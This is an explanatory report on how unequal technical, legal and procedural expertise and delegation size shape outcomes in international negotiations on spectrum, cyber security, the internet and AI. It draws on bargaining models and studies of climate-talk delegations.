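# How gaps in technical expertise affect international negotiations on AI, telecoms, cyber security and the internet

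## Who negotiates, and what kinds of expertise they need

Governments negotiate over technologies that cross borders. They decide which radio frequencies satellites may use, how states should behave in each other's computer networks, who looks after the internet's naming system and, since about 2019, what rules should apply to artificial intelligence (AI). In law, the governments in most of these talks are equals. The UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* give each member one vote, whatever its size.

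A state's delegation, the group it registers for a negotiation, may include officials, company staff and outside advisers. Delegations are very unequal, and one government may send dozens of engineers and lawyers while another sends a single official to cover every subject on the agenda. An expertise gap is a difference between negotiating parties in the technical, legal and procedural knowledge their staff can apply to a text. It is hard to establish whether this gap changes the bargaining outcome (what the agreed text gives each party, compared with what that party wanted at the start), because states with many experts also tend to have market power. Market power is influence that comes from controlling markets, firms or technology that others need, and a state that has it might get its way even with mediocre negotiators.

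### Four arenas

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) dates from 1865 and is now a UN agency with 194 member states. Every three to four years its members hold a World Radiocommunication Conference to revise the Radio Regulations, a treaty that binds all member states and divides the radio spectrum among uses such as mobile phones, broadcasting and weather satellites. The last conference met in Dubai in 2023 and the next is due in 2027. The ITU also publishes technical standards, which are mostly voluntary. Its Plenipotentiary Conference meets every four years to set its programme. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reported that 179 member states took part in the Plenipotentiary Conference that ended in November 2026 and reached consensus on priorities that now include AI.

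The security of computer networks has been on the UN General Assembly's agenda since 1998. Between 2004 and 2021, six Groups of Governmental Experts, each with 15 to 25 states, worked on how international law and voluntary norms apply to states' conduct online. In 2019 a working group open to all UN members began work alongside them. It later replaced them, and in July 2025 its members agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. These groups produce non-binding reports by consensus. A separate committee, also open to all states, negotiated the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and which is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it.

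No single organisation governs the internet. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company founded in California in 1998, coordinates domain names. Businesses, engineers, user groups and governments all take part in its policy work, and its contracts require the companies that run and sell domain names to follow its rules. Governments advise ICANN's board but have no vote on it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), active since 1986, writes the technical standards that networks use to exchange data. It has no formal members, anyone can contribute through its mailing lists, and adopting its standards is voluntary. Unlike the work of these two bodies, the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, was a negotiation between governments in the usual sense. It ended in declarations, and the UN General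 Assembly reviewed progress on them in December 2025.

AI is the newest of these fields, and its negotiations are the most scattered. A series of summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration. More than 60 endorsed the Paris statement of February 2025. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, counts both among the frameworks that companies and civil society attend but whose texts only governments endorse. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, drafted a convention on AI with its observer states and six other countries and opened it for signature in 2024. The convention is a treaty, while the UN's work on AI is less binding. That work includes a recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO, the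 UN's education and science agency, adopted in 2021, General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and two newer bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that first met in July 2026.

### How a multilateral text is made

The ITU publishes its procedure in unusual detail, so its radio conferences are a good model of the stages of a negotiation. Other talks shorten these stages or skip some.

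According to ITU's *World Radiocommunication Conferences (WRC)*, the general scope of a conference is set four to six years in advance, and the ITU Council sets the final agenda two years before the opening, with the agreement of a majority of member states. Each conference also drafts the agenda for the next one. PolicyTracker, a news service on spectrum policy, describes this as often one of the most contentious discussions, which makes sense because conferences revise the treaty on the basis of the agenda. A state that notices its interest in a frequency band only when the conference opens is several years too late to influence that agenda.

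Between conferences, study groups, which are standing technical committees, run calculations and experiments on each agenda item. Stafford (2012), then secretary of the International Amateur Radio Union, wrote that the official reason for this work is to base decisions on facts and not opinions. Soto Romero (2024), of the ITU's study groups department, explains that the studies depend on contributions from members, which include companies and universities as well as states. A preparatory meeting then combines the studies into one report, which offers one or more "methods" for settling each item. For the 2027 conference, ITU's *World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC)* listed a deadline of 23 October 2026 for the technical groups' draft text and a preparatory meeting planned for April 2027.

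States also write formal proposals. Under ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union*, the Secretary-General asks for them at least four months before the conference opens and must circulate them at least two months before. Each must contain the exact wording the state wants, and delegations may discuss it only if at least one other delegation supports it. Six regional groups prepare common proposals, which gives states one way to find supporters early. The 2023 conference had 6,024 proposals to get through in four weeks, or more than 200 a day.

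One meeting cannot handle all of that, so the conference divides the work. The full conference, or plenary, assigns items to committees. Committees create subcommittees, and both create working groups. Delegates put square brackets around disputed wording and remove them as they agree. The ITU's rules make some allowance for the effect on small delegations by requiring the steering committee to avoid overlapping meetings "wherever possible in view of the limited number of members of some delegations".

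The UN climate talks show how hard it is for a small delegation to follow a whole negotiation, though they fall outside the four fields covered here. *Becoming a UNFCCC delegate* (2026), a guide by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) for newcomers from the poorest countries, describes an annual conference with around 100 agenda items and up to six formal meetings at once. There are also informal consultations, drafting groups and what delegates call "informal informals", some of which never appear on the daily programme. The small meetings are held in English without interpreters, and near the end of the conference they may resume at 2 a.m. and last until 6. When six meetings run at once, a delegation of two misses at least four, so IIED advises small delegations to work through a larger group of countries that can divide the meetings among them.

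ITU rules allow decisions by simple majority, with abstentions not counted and a tie meaning rejection, but radio conferences almost never vote. PolicyTracker attributes this to the ITU having no means of policing the Radio Regulations, so states comply only with what they have accepted. In the climate talks, consensus is legally necessary on matters of substance because the parties have never agreed on a voting rule for them. The General Assembly votes more readily, by simple majority on most questions and by two-thirds on important ones. Consensus seems to favour small states because any delegation can object, but a delegation can do so only if it is in the room and understands the text.

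The last stage is the final act. An editorial committee tidies the wording without changing its meaning, and the plenary reads the text twice. Delegates can still object at either reading, but by then the text is a package, and most parties would lose something if it were reopened. The delegations sign after the second reading. States may attach declarations to their signatures, which the ITU prints with the Final Acts (ITU, *Conference Publications*). If the text is an ordinary treaty, each state then has to ratify it at home.

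### Four kinds of expertise

A delegate could follow all of those stages and still not know whether a given text was good for the country. Judging that takes several kinds of knowledge, and one person rarely has them all.

Technical expertise means knowing what a provision would do in the physical world or inside a machine. For example, item 1.10 on the agenda of the 2027 radio conference concerns power limits for satellite services at 71–76 and 81–86 GHz, which are meant to protect fixed links and mobile services on the ground in the same bands. One kind of limit applies to power flux density, the power that arrives on each square metre of ground. Engineers write such limits in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which three extra decibels mean about twice the power. If a draft has two proposed limits in brackets, three decibels apart, the difference can look minor even though the higher limit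 allows about twice the interference. A delegate needs to recognise this, and also needs to know what equipment their country has on the ground.

Negotiators need legal expertise to know what force a text will have. At an ITU conference, a promise can go into a treaty article or a resolution, and the wording may be the same in both. According to ITU's *What’s the difference between types of texts?*, published for a 2012 treaty conference, an article obliges the states that ratify it, while a resolution is in principle not binding on states and mostly instructs the ITU's own organs. A delegation that accepts its paragraph in a resolution has gained something, but in principle it has not bound other governments. Another state can also enter a reservation, a formal statement that frees it from a particular part of the treaty.

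Procedural expertise includes knowing the order in which proposals are put to a vote. Under rule 90 of the General Assembly, when several amendments compete, members vote first on the one furthest from the original proposal. If a draft calls for a review every eight years, and two amendments would change this to every six years or every two, the Assembly votes on two years first. If that passes, the six-year amendment falls without a vote, because the two are incompatible. A delegate who prefers six years but can accept two might vote yes to the first amendment, expecting to choose between them later, and so help eliminate the six-year option. The ITU votes in the same order, and its committees may not vote on the same amendment twice.

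Private information, by contrast, consists of facts that a firm has and others cannot work out. In the case of the satellite limits, any competent engineer can calculate the interference at a given power level, but only the satellite operator knows how many customers it would lose if the limit were three decibels tighter, or whether it has a redesign ready that would make the tighter limit easy to meet. The official preparatory report is unlikely to help, since ITU guidelines keep promotional and commercial information out of its background sections. A government has few ways to check an operator's claim that a limit would end its service.

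A state can fill gaps in technical, legal and procedural expertise by hiring experts, training them, or sharing them with its neighbours. But it can get a company's unpublished figures only from the company, by persuasion or by law, or from someone who has taken measurements there.

### Two gaps

Expertise can be unequal both between states and between states and firms. One delegation may understand a draft better than another, and a company may know more about the subject of the talks than any government present, including the rich ones. Narrowing the gap between states does not by itself narrow the gap with firms. For example, fifty small countries could pool their lawyers and still depend on the same few companies for technical facts.

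Firms also take part in negotiations in several ways. At the ITU they contribute to studies in their own name, and in most arenas their employees can sit in national delegations. In Natorski's account, states kept control of AI talks throughout the period up to mid-2025. They set agendas, negotiated the final commitments and took responsibility for carrying them out, while other participants mostly offered advice. The account is convincing about who makes the decisions, but it leaves open where those people get their understanding of the technology.

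For AI, both gaps start from a very uneven distribution of capacity. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index for 2025 that put China's share of AI patents at 69.7% and that of the United States at 14.2%, leaving about 16% for all other countries. Patents are a rough measure because they reflect national filing habits as well as technical skill, and they don't measure how good a country's diplomats are. The American share surely understates American strength, since the paper also reports that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States.

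Still, the concentration is hard to dispute. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment on the July 2026 dialogue in Geneva, links the concentration of advanced chips, computing power and AI capability in those two countries to other governments' weak position in shaping standards, because those governments depend on systems they neither build nor fully control. This argument is at least as much about market power as about expertise, since a country that depends on such systems might send excellent negotiators and still have little to bargain with.

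## How knowing more changes a bargain

A few simple models from economics help separate the effects of expertise from those of market power. The numbers below are only illustrative, but they make it easier to see where knowledge changes a bargain and where it doesn't.

### Advice about a single clause

Suppose a radio conference is considering a clause that would let satellites transmit at higher power. For one small state, the clause is worth +4 if it brings new broadband service and the country's ground links keep working, and −6 if the signals disrupt those links. The state's officials cannot tell which will happen and think the two equally likely. Accepting is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1 on average and refusing is worth 0, so they refuse.

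If an engineer can always tell the two cases apart, the state accepts the clause only when it is good. Its average result rises to ½ × 4 = +2, which is also the most it should pay for advice on this clause.

Real engineers make mistakes. Let q be the probability that the adviser is right, whichever case applies. A state that follows the advice accepts a good clause with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so on average it gets

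½ × q × 4 − ½ × (1 − q) × 6 = 5q − 3

If the adviser is right 80% of the time (q = 0.8), following the advice gives the state an expected payoff of 1. At q = 0.6 the expected payoff is 0, the same as refusing without any advice. Below 0.6 the officials do better to ignore the adviser and refuse. An adviser who is right 55% of the time is therefore more accurate than a coin toss but of no use here, so a small improvement in a delegation's expertise may have no effect on what it agrees to.

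An uninformed state sometimes accepts a clause instead of refusing it. If a clause were equally likely to bring +6 or −4, accepting it blindly would bring +1 on average but harm the country half the time. Perfect advice would raise the average to 3. An expertise gap can therefore lead one state to block clauses that would have helped it and another to accept clauses that hurt it, depending on what their officials expected beforehand. In a forum that works by consensus, a mistaken refusal also hurts every other delegation that wanted the clause. Those delegations then have a reason to advise the state, but they also have an interest in what it decides.

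### When the adviser wants the clause

A state might ask a satellite operator whether a proposed clause is safe, because the operator knows more about its signals than any engineer the state could hire. But if the operator earns money whenever the clause passes, it will call the clause safe whether or not it is. Officials who believed it would accept a bad clause as readily as a good one. Those who see its incentive will ignore the advice and refuse the clause, as they would have done with no adviser.

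Economists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot check. *Cheap Talk*, a lecture for an MIT course (Wolitzky 2024), gives the general result that if the sender always wants the receiver to say yes, no message carries any information. The state therefore gains more from an independent engineer who is right 80% of the time than from a company that always knows the right answer but always recommends accepting. Officials who don't notice the company's interest do worst, because they accept every time and get −1 on average. The company loses too, because it cannot convince the state in the half of cases where the clause would benefit both sides.

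Most advisers' interests only partly match the state's. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an adviser can credibly tell the state. Suppose the best power limit for the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the operator advising it knows the value. The operator wants a limit 0.1 higher than that. It cannot credibly report an exact figure, because if officials believed its figures, it would add 0.1 to each one.

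A vaguer report can work if the operator says only whether the best limit is below or above 0.3, and officials choose the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. An operator that knows the best limit is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. If the best limit is lower, it prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, it prefers 0.65, so it reports honestly in those cases too. The officials' average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.031, a reduction of almost two-thirds. If the operator's bias reaches 0.25, the officials learn nothing even from a report this vague.

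Crawford and Sobel showed that informative messages always take the form of ranges. They also showed that the listener does better as the two sides' interests move closer, if both settle on the most informative arrangement available. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to that paper, fixed errors in part of the proof, and the theorem still holds.

All of this assumes that the officials cannot check what they are told. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a second family of models, in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. If the operator has measurements that officials can verify, it will hand them over when the clause is safe. If it hands over nothing, officials can infer that the clause is not safe, and the state gets the full +2. But the state needs some expertise of its own to verify the measurements. The paper treats the two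 families as ends of a continuum, and most real advice probably falls between them, since a company caught lying may face consequences later.

Officials may also learn more by asking a different question. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and earns the same whichever one the buyer takes. The seller has reason to praise both, but it can credibly say which is better. That information raises the probability of a purchase from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain on average. Similarly, an operator might answer more honestly if an official asks which of two safeguards would better protect ground links, rather than whether the clause is safe. This depends on the operator not caring which safeguard the state picks. Wolitzky doubts such honesty is robust, because even a slight private preference could determine the answer.

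Another option is to consult two companies and accept the clause only if both vouch for it. Neither can then push a bad clause through by lying alone, but if both gain from the clause, they can both lie.

### What a state can fall back on

So far the state has only had to say yes or no. In most negotiations the parties also divide something, and the division depends on their outside options, meaning what each party gets if there is no agreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for this in 1950. The parties settle on the split that makes the product of their gains over their outside options as large as possible, as *Bargaining Solutions* (2026), a set of university lecture notes, sets out. If the total to be shared is S and the outside options are d1 and d2, the first party gets

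share = d1 + ½ (S − d1 − d2)

Each party receives the value of its outside option, and the two split the rest equally. The rule gives an equal split because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.

Suppose a deal is worth S = 10 points and the other side could get 2 without it. If the small state can get 4 elsewhere, perhaps from a rival operator, there are 4 points left to split. An equal split gives the small state 6 in total and the other side 4.

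Now suppose the state's officials don't know about the rival offer, and the other side doesn't know either or keeps quiet. Both sides bargain as though the state's outside option were 0. They split 8 points and the state gets 4, the same as the rival offer would have given it. An adviser who found that offer in time would have gained the state 2 more points.

A state with no rival offer, whose outside option really is 0, also gets 4, even if its experts are excellent, because there is no better offer for them to find. It gets the same terms as the first state, but because it lacks market power rather than knowledge. To improve its share of the 10, it has to create an alternative, for instance by attracting a second supplier. Each point added to its outside option raises its share by half a point.

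Experts can still help that state if they find wording that raises the total from 10 to 12, because its share then rises from 4 to 5. Tallberg (2002) notes in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, a conference paper, that negotiation theorists routinely separate enlarging the pie from dividing it. An expertise gap can affect both, but market power mainly affects the division.

Nash's rule is a benchmark, and people do not always follow it. Nalebuff (2019) cites an experiment in which participants came closer to making equal sacrifices, measured from the best each could hope for, than to making equal gains. With the numbers above, both methods give the same result. The state could hope for at most 8 and the other side for at most 6, so if each gives up 2, they again get 6 and 4. The results differ when one party loses more from a concession than the other gains.

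The rule also describes two parties, while an ITU conference has well over a hundred. Tallberg explains that states deal with this by forming coalitions, which theorists can model as two players. He also summarises Andrew Moravcsik's account of the main treaties of European integration, which explains them much as the formula does. In that account, the more a government valued an agreement compared with its best alternative, the less bargaining power it had.

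### Sharing the cost of an expert

Expert advice can cost a small state more than it is worth to that state. The engineer who is right 80% of the time is worth 1 to a small state facing the satellite clause. If she costs 1.5, the state would lose 0.5 by hiring her, so it goes without. The same advice is worth 10 to a state with ten times as much at stake, so that state hires her. This is one reason expertise and market power often go together.

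Several small states can avoid this problem by sharing the engineer, since she does the same calculations however many governments read them. If two states share her, each pays 0.75 and gains 0.25 overall. If three share her, each pays 0.5 and gains 0.5 overall.

One obstacle to hiring the engineer jointly is that each state would prefer the others to pay. If the report reaches all three anyway, a state that lets the other two pay gains 1 instead of 0.5. If all three do this, nobody hires the engineer and together they give up a net gain of 1.5. Tallberg describes such free-riding as the central problem whenever a group cannot exclude a member from what the others provide. The three could agree to keep the report from any state that has not paid, or fund the engineer from compulsory dues.

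The other obstacle is that the partners' interests may not coincide. If the engineer spends her month on interference with coastal radar, a landlocked partner learns nothing it can use and will stop contributing. If the clause harms one member exactly when it helps the other two, all three can still use her findings, but not to defend a common position. If she drafts for the majority, the third member is again taking advice from someone whose interests differ from its own. Regional groups and shared advice centres face both obstacles in practice.

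### Why chairs and secretariats gain influence

Even well-advised parties can miss a good deal. In the earlier example, two sides have 10 points to share. The state has an outside option of 4 and the other side has an outside option of 2, so they would gain 4 points by agreeing. If each side exaggerates in the hope of a better split, with the state claiming it could get 7 elsewhere and the other side claiming 4, their claims add up to 11 and the talks fail.

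Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argues that states give power to a chair to address three problems that tend to arise without one. Parties hide what they would accept, agendas become overcrowded or unstable, and nobody can speak for the group to outsiders. States therefore ask the chair to broker compromises, manage the agenda and represent them.

These tasks also give the chair knowledge that the delegations lack. Delegations tell the chair in private what they would accept, which they would not tell each other. The chair can also draw on the organisation's secretariat, its permanent staff, who build up technical expertise over many years and often have departments for legal and procedural questions. Tallberg notes that delegations could learn the technical and procedural material themselves, but that this would take them more resources. It is presumably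 hardest for a delegation of one or two people. When the chair negotiates with outsiders, the members can't easily tell how much of the result was the chair's doing.

The chair controls procedure, including the order of topics, the number of meetings and whether states meet all together or in small groups. The chair calls on delegates to speak and sums up what they have agreed. The chair may also replace competing proposals with a single text, and the other delegations then mostly argue over changes to someone else's draft.

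In the example, the state would accept any share from 4 to 8, and Nash's rule gives it 6. A chair who has heard both sides in private could propose a text that gives it 5 or 7, and both parties would still prefer either to no agreement. Tallberg expects chairs to help the parties reach an agreement that wastes nothing, and to steer them towards whichever such agreement the chairs themselves prefer. In the 2002 paper he measures a chair's effect on the division as the distance from the split that the parties' outside options would have produced.

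The chair's room to shape a deal depends on the decision rule. Suppose three states are negotiating a limit on a scale from 0 to 10. One accepts anything from 2 to 6, another from 4 to 8 and the third from 5 to 10. Under consensus, only a limit between 5 and 6 can pass, because all three must agree. If two votes are enough, anything from 4 to 8 can pass, which gives the chair four times as much room. Tallberg therefore expects chairs to have less influence over who gains when decisions are made by consensus, as they are at radio conferences and in most UN cyber groups.

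Who the chair is also matters. When the post rotates between governments, Tallberg expects them to tolerate some self-interest from the chair because each will have its turn. When they elect one of their own, he expects them to favour a state with moderate or weak preferences on the subject. When the chair is an official of the organisation, he expects the official to push the organisation's ideals. This favours the most ambitious states on each issue but is unlikely to favour the same government every time. Officials' preferences probably also matter when they only advise the chair. A secretariat might therefore narrow the expertise gap between states while gaining some influence over the text.

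Tallberg himself describes a serious rival to his theory. Sociological accounts hold that chairs persuade others because people regard the office as legitimate, and that most chairs sincerely try to be neutral. He accepts that random patterns of influence, or influence that came mainly from other sources, would count against his view. In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union* (2006), he concluded that governments holding the EU's rotating presidency had made negotiations more efficient and had also shaped who gained from them. The EU is an unusual organisation, so this evidence may not apply to the UN. Blavoukos and Bourantonis studied four UN cases and traced the results of a chair's efforts to the chair's mandate, resources and formal constraints, especially decision rules. This fits the weight Tallberg gives to rules, but it is not direct evidence that UN chairs shift outcomes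 in their own favour.

### Telling the explanations apart

Expertise, votes and market power can each explain why a state got what it wanted, and in any one negotiation all three may favour the same outcome. The three explanations lead to different predictions when one of these factors changes and the others stay the same.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
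|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A state gets better terms after its advice improves, with the same votes and the same outside option. The gains are largest on obscure technical clauses. | Better advice changes nothing, or badly staffed states do as well as well-staffed ones with similar markets. |
| Votes | The larger coalition gets its way where a majority can decide, and loses that advantage under consensus. | A coalition that could easily win a vote gives way to a few opponents. |
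| Market power | States that can do without the agreement get their terms under any voting rule, even with few negotiators. | States with good outside options accept terms they opposed, or states with poor ones regularly get more than Nash's formula would give them. |

Comparing rich and poor states, or large and small delegations, is a weak test of whether expertise changes a bargain, because expertise and market power tend to go together. Following one state through two conferences where it had different advisers is more informative, since its vote counts the same at both and its market probably changed little.

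The stage at which a state gets its way is also a clue to whether expertise or market power was responsible. Expertise should matter most early, when engineers write the studies and delegations draft their proposals. Market power can matter as late as ratification, when a state that lost the argument can stay out. If a coalition outvotes the countries that operate most of the satellites, and those countries then refuse to be bound, their market power limits the effect of the wording the coalition voted through.

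The explanations can also depend on each other. A coalition may have enough votes to pass an amendment but nobody who can draft one that does what its members want. If it then accepts the other side's text, market power seems to explain the result, although a competent drafter might have changed the outcome. The best evidence in such a case is whether the coalition proposed a workable text of its own and, if so, what happened to it.

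## Delegation size and bargaining success

A state benefits from what its delegates know only if it has enough of them to attend the meetings, read the drafts and stay until the end. Delegation size is therefore the most direct way an expertise gap might change a bargaining outcome. Most statistical research on delegation size concerns the UN climate talks, because the UN publishes their participant lists and the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a daily report, summarises what countries say in the open meetings.

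### What extra delegates can do

Extra delegates can cover overlapping meetings. The climate talks formally limit simultaneous meetings to two, but the limit does not cover informal consultations. Klöck and Castro (2022), in *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations*, cite a count of at least 17 simultaneous meetings at the 2014 conference.

If the six parallel meetings in IIED's guide ran for 16 hours a day, and each delegate could follow a discussion properly for eight of those hours, a state would need 12 people to follow everything. Two more people would double a two-person delegation's coverage, from a sixth of the talks to a third, but would add nothing to the coverage of a 100-person delegation. If coverage is what matters, extra delegates should help very small delegations a lot and large ones hardly at all.

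In practice delegates also have to meet journalists and other delegations. Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2024), in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, roughly estimate that a delegation to a climate conference needs at least 15 people. They drew on earlier research, including a survey in which most negotiators from small island states wanted between four and ten delegates, and a report describing delegations of around 17 as badly stretched.

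Larger delegations can also specialise. They often have a person or a team for each subject, while a delegate in a small delegation covers several subjects and has less time to read the documents on each. In the earlier example of the satellite clause, advice was worthless unless the adviser was right more than 60% of the time. A delegate who covers six subjects could fall below that level on all six, even if the same person would be well above it when covering only one.

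When talks run through the night, large delegations can take turns to sleep, but small ones cannot. Talks can also overrun by days. The final meeting of the 2011 climate conference ended 36 hours late, and some delegates from poorer countries have to leave such conferences before the end to catch their flights. Vlček's *How Many at the Table?* quotes an account of the 2000 talks in The Hague, where the United States had 150 delegates in a luxury hotel and Mozambique had three in a noisy youth hostel.

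Radio conferences put similar demands on staff. *Written Testimony of Grace Koh* (Koh, 2026), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes the 2019 conference, where Koh led the American delegation. Working groups meet all day and often into the evening, and in the final week they frequently run late into the night. Chairs also call smaller drafting groups, where delegates speak more candidly and reach compromises faster than in formal sessions. A state with too few delegates to cover these meetings may miss the one that settles the wording it cares about.

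### Whether larger delegations get more

Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, tested whether states with larger delegations got more of what they wanted. His team interviewed delegates from 56 countries in 2009 and 2010 and asked for their country's position on eight issues, including emission targets, the use of carbon markets, who should pay for adaptation and how to verify what countries do. He then compared these positions with the Cancun Agreements, which the climate conference adopted in December 2010. For each country and issue he calculated

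success = 100 × (1 − distance from position to outcome ÷ largest possible distance)

For example, on adaptation finance, a position of 0 meant voluntary private funding and 100 meant mandatory payments of about $100 billion a year by industrialised countries. If the outcome had been 70, the worst-placed state would have been 70 points away. A state that wanted 100 would have been 30 points away, with a success score of 57.

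A state may lose on seven issues and still be content if it cared only about the eighth. Weiler therefore also calculated an overall score that gave more weight to the issues each country talked about most. He took the weights from the *Bulletin*'s record of 11 negotiating rounds between 2007 and 2009. Since small countries spoke rarely, he based half of each weight on the statements of the country's main coalition. He could find weights for only six of the eight issues. To get the overall score, he squared the success scores, averaged them using the weights and took the square root. For example, a country that scored 90 on an issue that took up 80% of its statements and 20 on its only other issue would get 81 overall, compared with a plain average of 55.

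Delegation size made almost no difference. With GDP and other factors held constant, each extra delegate was associated with 0.01 more points of success, with a standard error of 0.08. On that estimate, 100 extra delegates would add one point on the 100-point scale, give or take about 16. The weighted estimate was slightly negative. Delegation size was significant only when Weiler left out GDP, which suggests it was then a proxy for economic power.

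GDP itself mattered much more. Weiler estimated that the largest economy scored over 30 points higher than the smallest, other things equal. The countries most vulnerable to climate change scored about 16 points higher than the least vulnerable, perhaps because their claims carried moral weight. Taking extreme positions reduced a country's success, and this was probably his strongest finding.

The United States had the second most extreme positions on average and scored 15 out of 100 overall, while New Zealand came first with 95. These scores don't fit a simple account in which the most powerful country wins, either. But Weiler points out that the agreements committed developed countries to jointly raise $100 billion a year without fixing each country's share, so the United States could lose on the wording and still decide how much to pay. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that it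 lacked market power.

Weiler's result is a reason for more caution about claims that delegation size is decisive. *Which Countries Send More Delegates to Climate Change Conferences?* (Kaya and Steuer Schofield, 2020) cites his paper as evidence that delegation size indicates power and voice, but his regressions support this only if they leave out GDP.

Delegation size could still matter. The smallest delegation in his data had five people, so the data leave out delegations of one or two, which extra staff should help most. His model also assumes that the sixth delegate adds as much as the 106th.

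The weights may also hide some of the effect. A delegation can speak only in the meetings it attends, so a lack of staff can look like a lack of interest. If a country with three delegates ignores carbon markets because nobody is free to follow them, its poor result on that issue counts for little in its overall score.

A more basic problem is that Weiler measured success against the position each delegate gave in the interview. A state scores 100 when a clause it asked for passes, even if its staff asked for the clause without understanding that it would harm the state. Expertise helps states decide what to ask for, but this kind of study cannot detect mistakes at that stage.

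### Why headcounts mislead

Comparing large and small delegations is difficult partly because wealth affects both attendance and results. Kaya and Steuer Schofield analysed delegations to the annual climate conferences from 1995 to 2015 and found that richer countries sent more people, though only up to a point. At the 2015 conference in Paris, Canada had 287 delegates and Eritrea had three.

A government's interest in the outcome also affects both the size of its delegation and its bargaining success. Kaya and Steuer Schofield found that countries with higher carbon emissions per person, and members of the oil exporters' group OPEC, sent larger delegations. They found little sign that countries more vulnerable to climate change did so. A government that fears for its oil revenue will probably also lobby other capitals before the conference and refuse more firmly during the talks. If it then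 does well, anyone comparing only delegation sizes will attribute the effects of that lobbying and firmness to the number of delegates.

Many of the people on delegation lists do not negotiate. According to Klöck and colleagues, delegations may include security and logistics staff, members of campaign groups, and employees of fossil fuel companies. Klöck and Castro note that Guinea had 398 delegates at the Paris climate talks and two at the next technical session in Bonn. Its climate expertise did not fall that much in the months between, so the Bonn figure is probably a better guide to how many of its officials could follow the technical work.

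Counts also vary widely from year to year. India sent 35 people to the 2019 conference and 808 to the 2023 one, and Rwanda's delegations ranged from 11 to 191 over a similar period. Weiler used a single count, from Cancun. If a count is a noisy measure of negotiating staff, the noise tends to shrink its estimated effect towards zero, which could hide a real benefit. Wealth and interest bias the estimate the other way, making large delegations look more effective than they are.

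The same study by Klöck and colleagues shows that the gap in numbers is no longer simply between rich and poor countries. Between 2015 and 2023 the average delegation had 61 people. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, a low-income country, averaged 298, and Tuvalu, with about 11,000 inhabitants, averaged 26. Iceland, which is rich, averaged fewer than 15. At the 2023 conference only 16 countries had delegations of 15 or fewer. A longer delegation list does not necessarily mean more negotiators, so these figures do not show that most of the gap in negotiating capacity has closed.

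Kaya and Steuer Schofield found that countries send fewer people when the conference is farther from their capital, which suggests a better test. The venue moves from year to year, which changes the size of a country's delegation but not the country's wealth or stake in the talks. Researchers could compare how well the same country does at nearby and distant conferences. This would work only if the extra people at nearby conferences included negotiators, and if being close to the host did not bring other advantages.

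### Whether small delegations can make up for it

A small delegation might do better than its size suggests if its members are very capable. Klöck and Castro looked for signs of this in the participant lists of 54 climate meetings between 1995 and 2019. They covered 112 countries with populations of 11 million or less and counted government delegates separately from outside experts and support staff.

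Government delegations from these 112 countries averaged four people up to 2007 and 12 from 2008 onwards. Most of the growth was at the large annual conferences, where the average rose from six to 18, compared with a rise from three to five at the technical sessions between them. On average, 27 countries sent nobody to a technical session and 13 sent nobody to an annual conference, although almost all of the 112 attended the most recent annual conferences.

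Klöck and Castro looked at whether small delegations brought in outside experts, sent experienced negotiators or kept the same people from one meeting to the next. Among the poorest countries and small island states, the share of outside experts rose with delegation size up to about ten government delegates and then fell. In developed countries' delegations, the share averaged no more than about 10% at any size. Many very small delegations had no outside experts, while some were made up entirely of them.

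One study of climate negotiations measured a delegation's experience as the average number of earlier climate meetings attended by the most experienced quarter of its members. On average, experience increased with delegation size up to about ten delegates and then declined. The most experienced delegations were tiny, with a few people who had been to almost every meeting since the talks began. But experience also varied most among the smallest delegations, since one retirement can reduce a delegation's experience to zero.

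Among developing countries, the smallest delegations to the annual conferences had the highest share of delegates who had attended the previous meeting. There was no clear pattern among developed countries.

Experience and continuity scores decline among large delegations partly because of how they are calculated. The experience score averages the most experienced quarter of a delegation, which is one person in a delegation of four and ten in a delegation of 40. If each delegation has a single veteran of 30 meetings and everyone else is new, the small one scores 30 and the large one scores 3, though they have the same experience to draw on. A large delegation can also bring back all its negotiators and still have a low continuity score because it has added newcomers. The decline is therefore not good evidence that small states chose their people more carefully.

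Klöck and Castro describe their results as a rough first exploration and say the data are very noisy. They did not measure outcomes, so the study does not show whether experienced delegates or outside experts got their countries a better deal. They cite researchers who attribute Saudi Arabia's unusual influence in the climate talks partly to a skilful lead negotiator and a stable team. That is plausible, but the country's oil wealth may also explain some of its influence.

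### Speaking, voting and finding support

Having people in the room should also make a state more likely to speak and vote. The political scientist Diana Panke has studied this in the UN and other international organisations. As Vlček summarises her work, richer countries speak more often and more proactively in negotiations, and countries with less money and fewer staff often don't vote at the end. Equal voting rights can therefore overstate the influence of poorly staffed states. Panke also found that states with more effective administrators and diplomats were more active and got better results. The effectiveness of a state's staff is closer to expertise than their number is.

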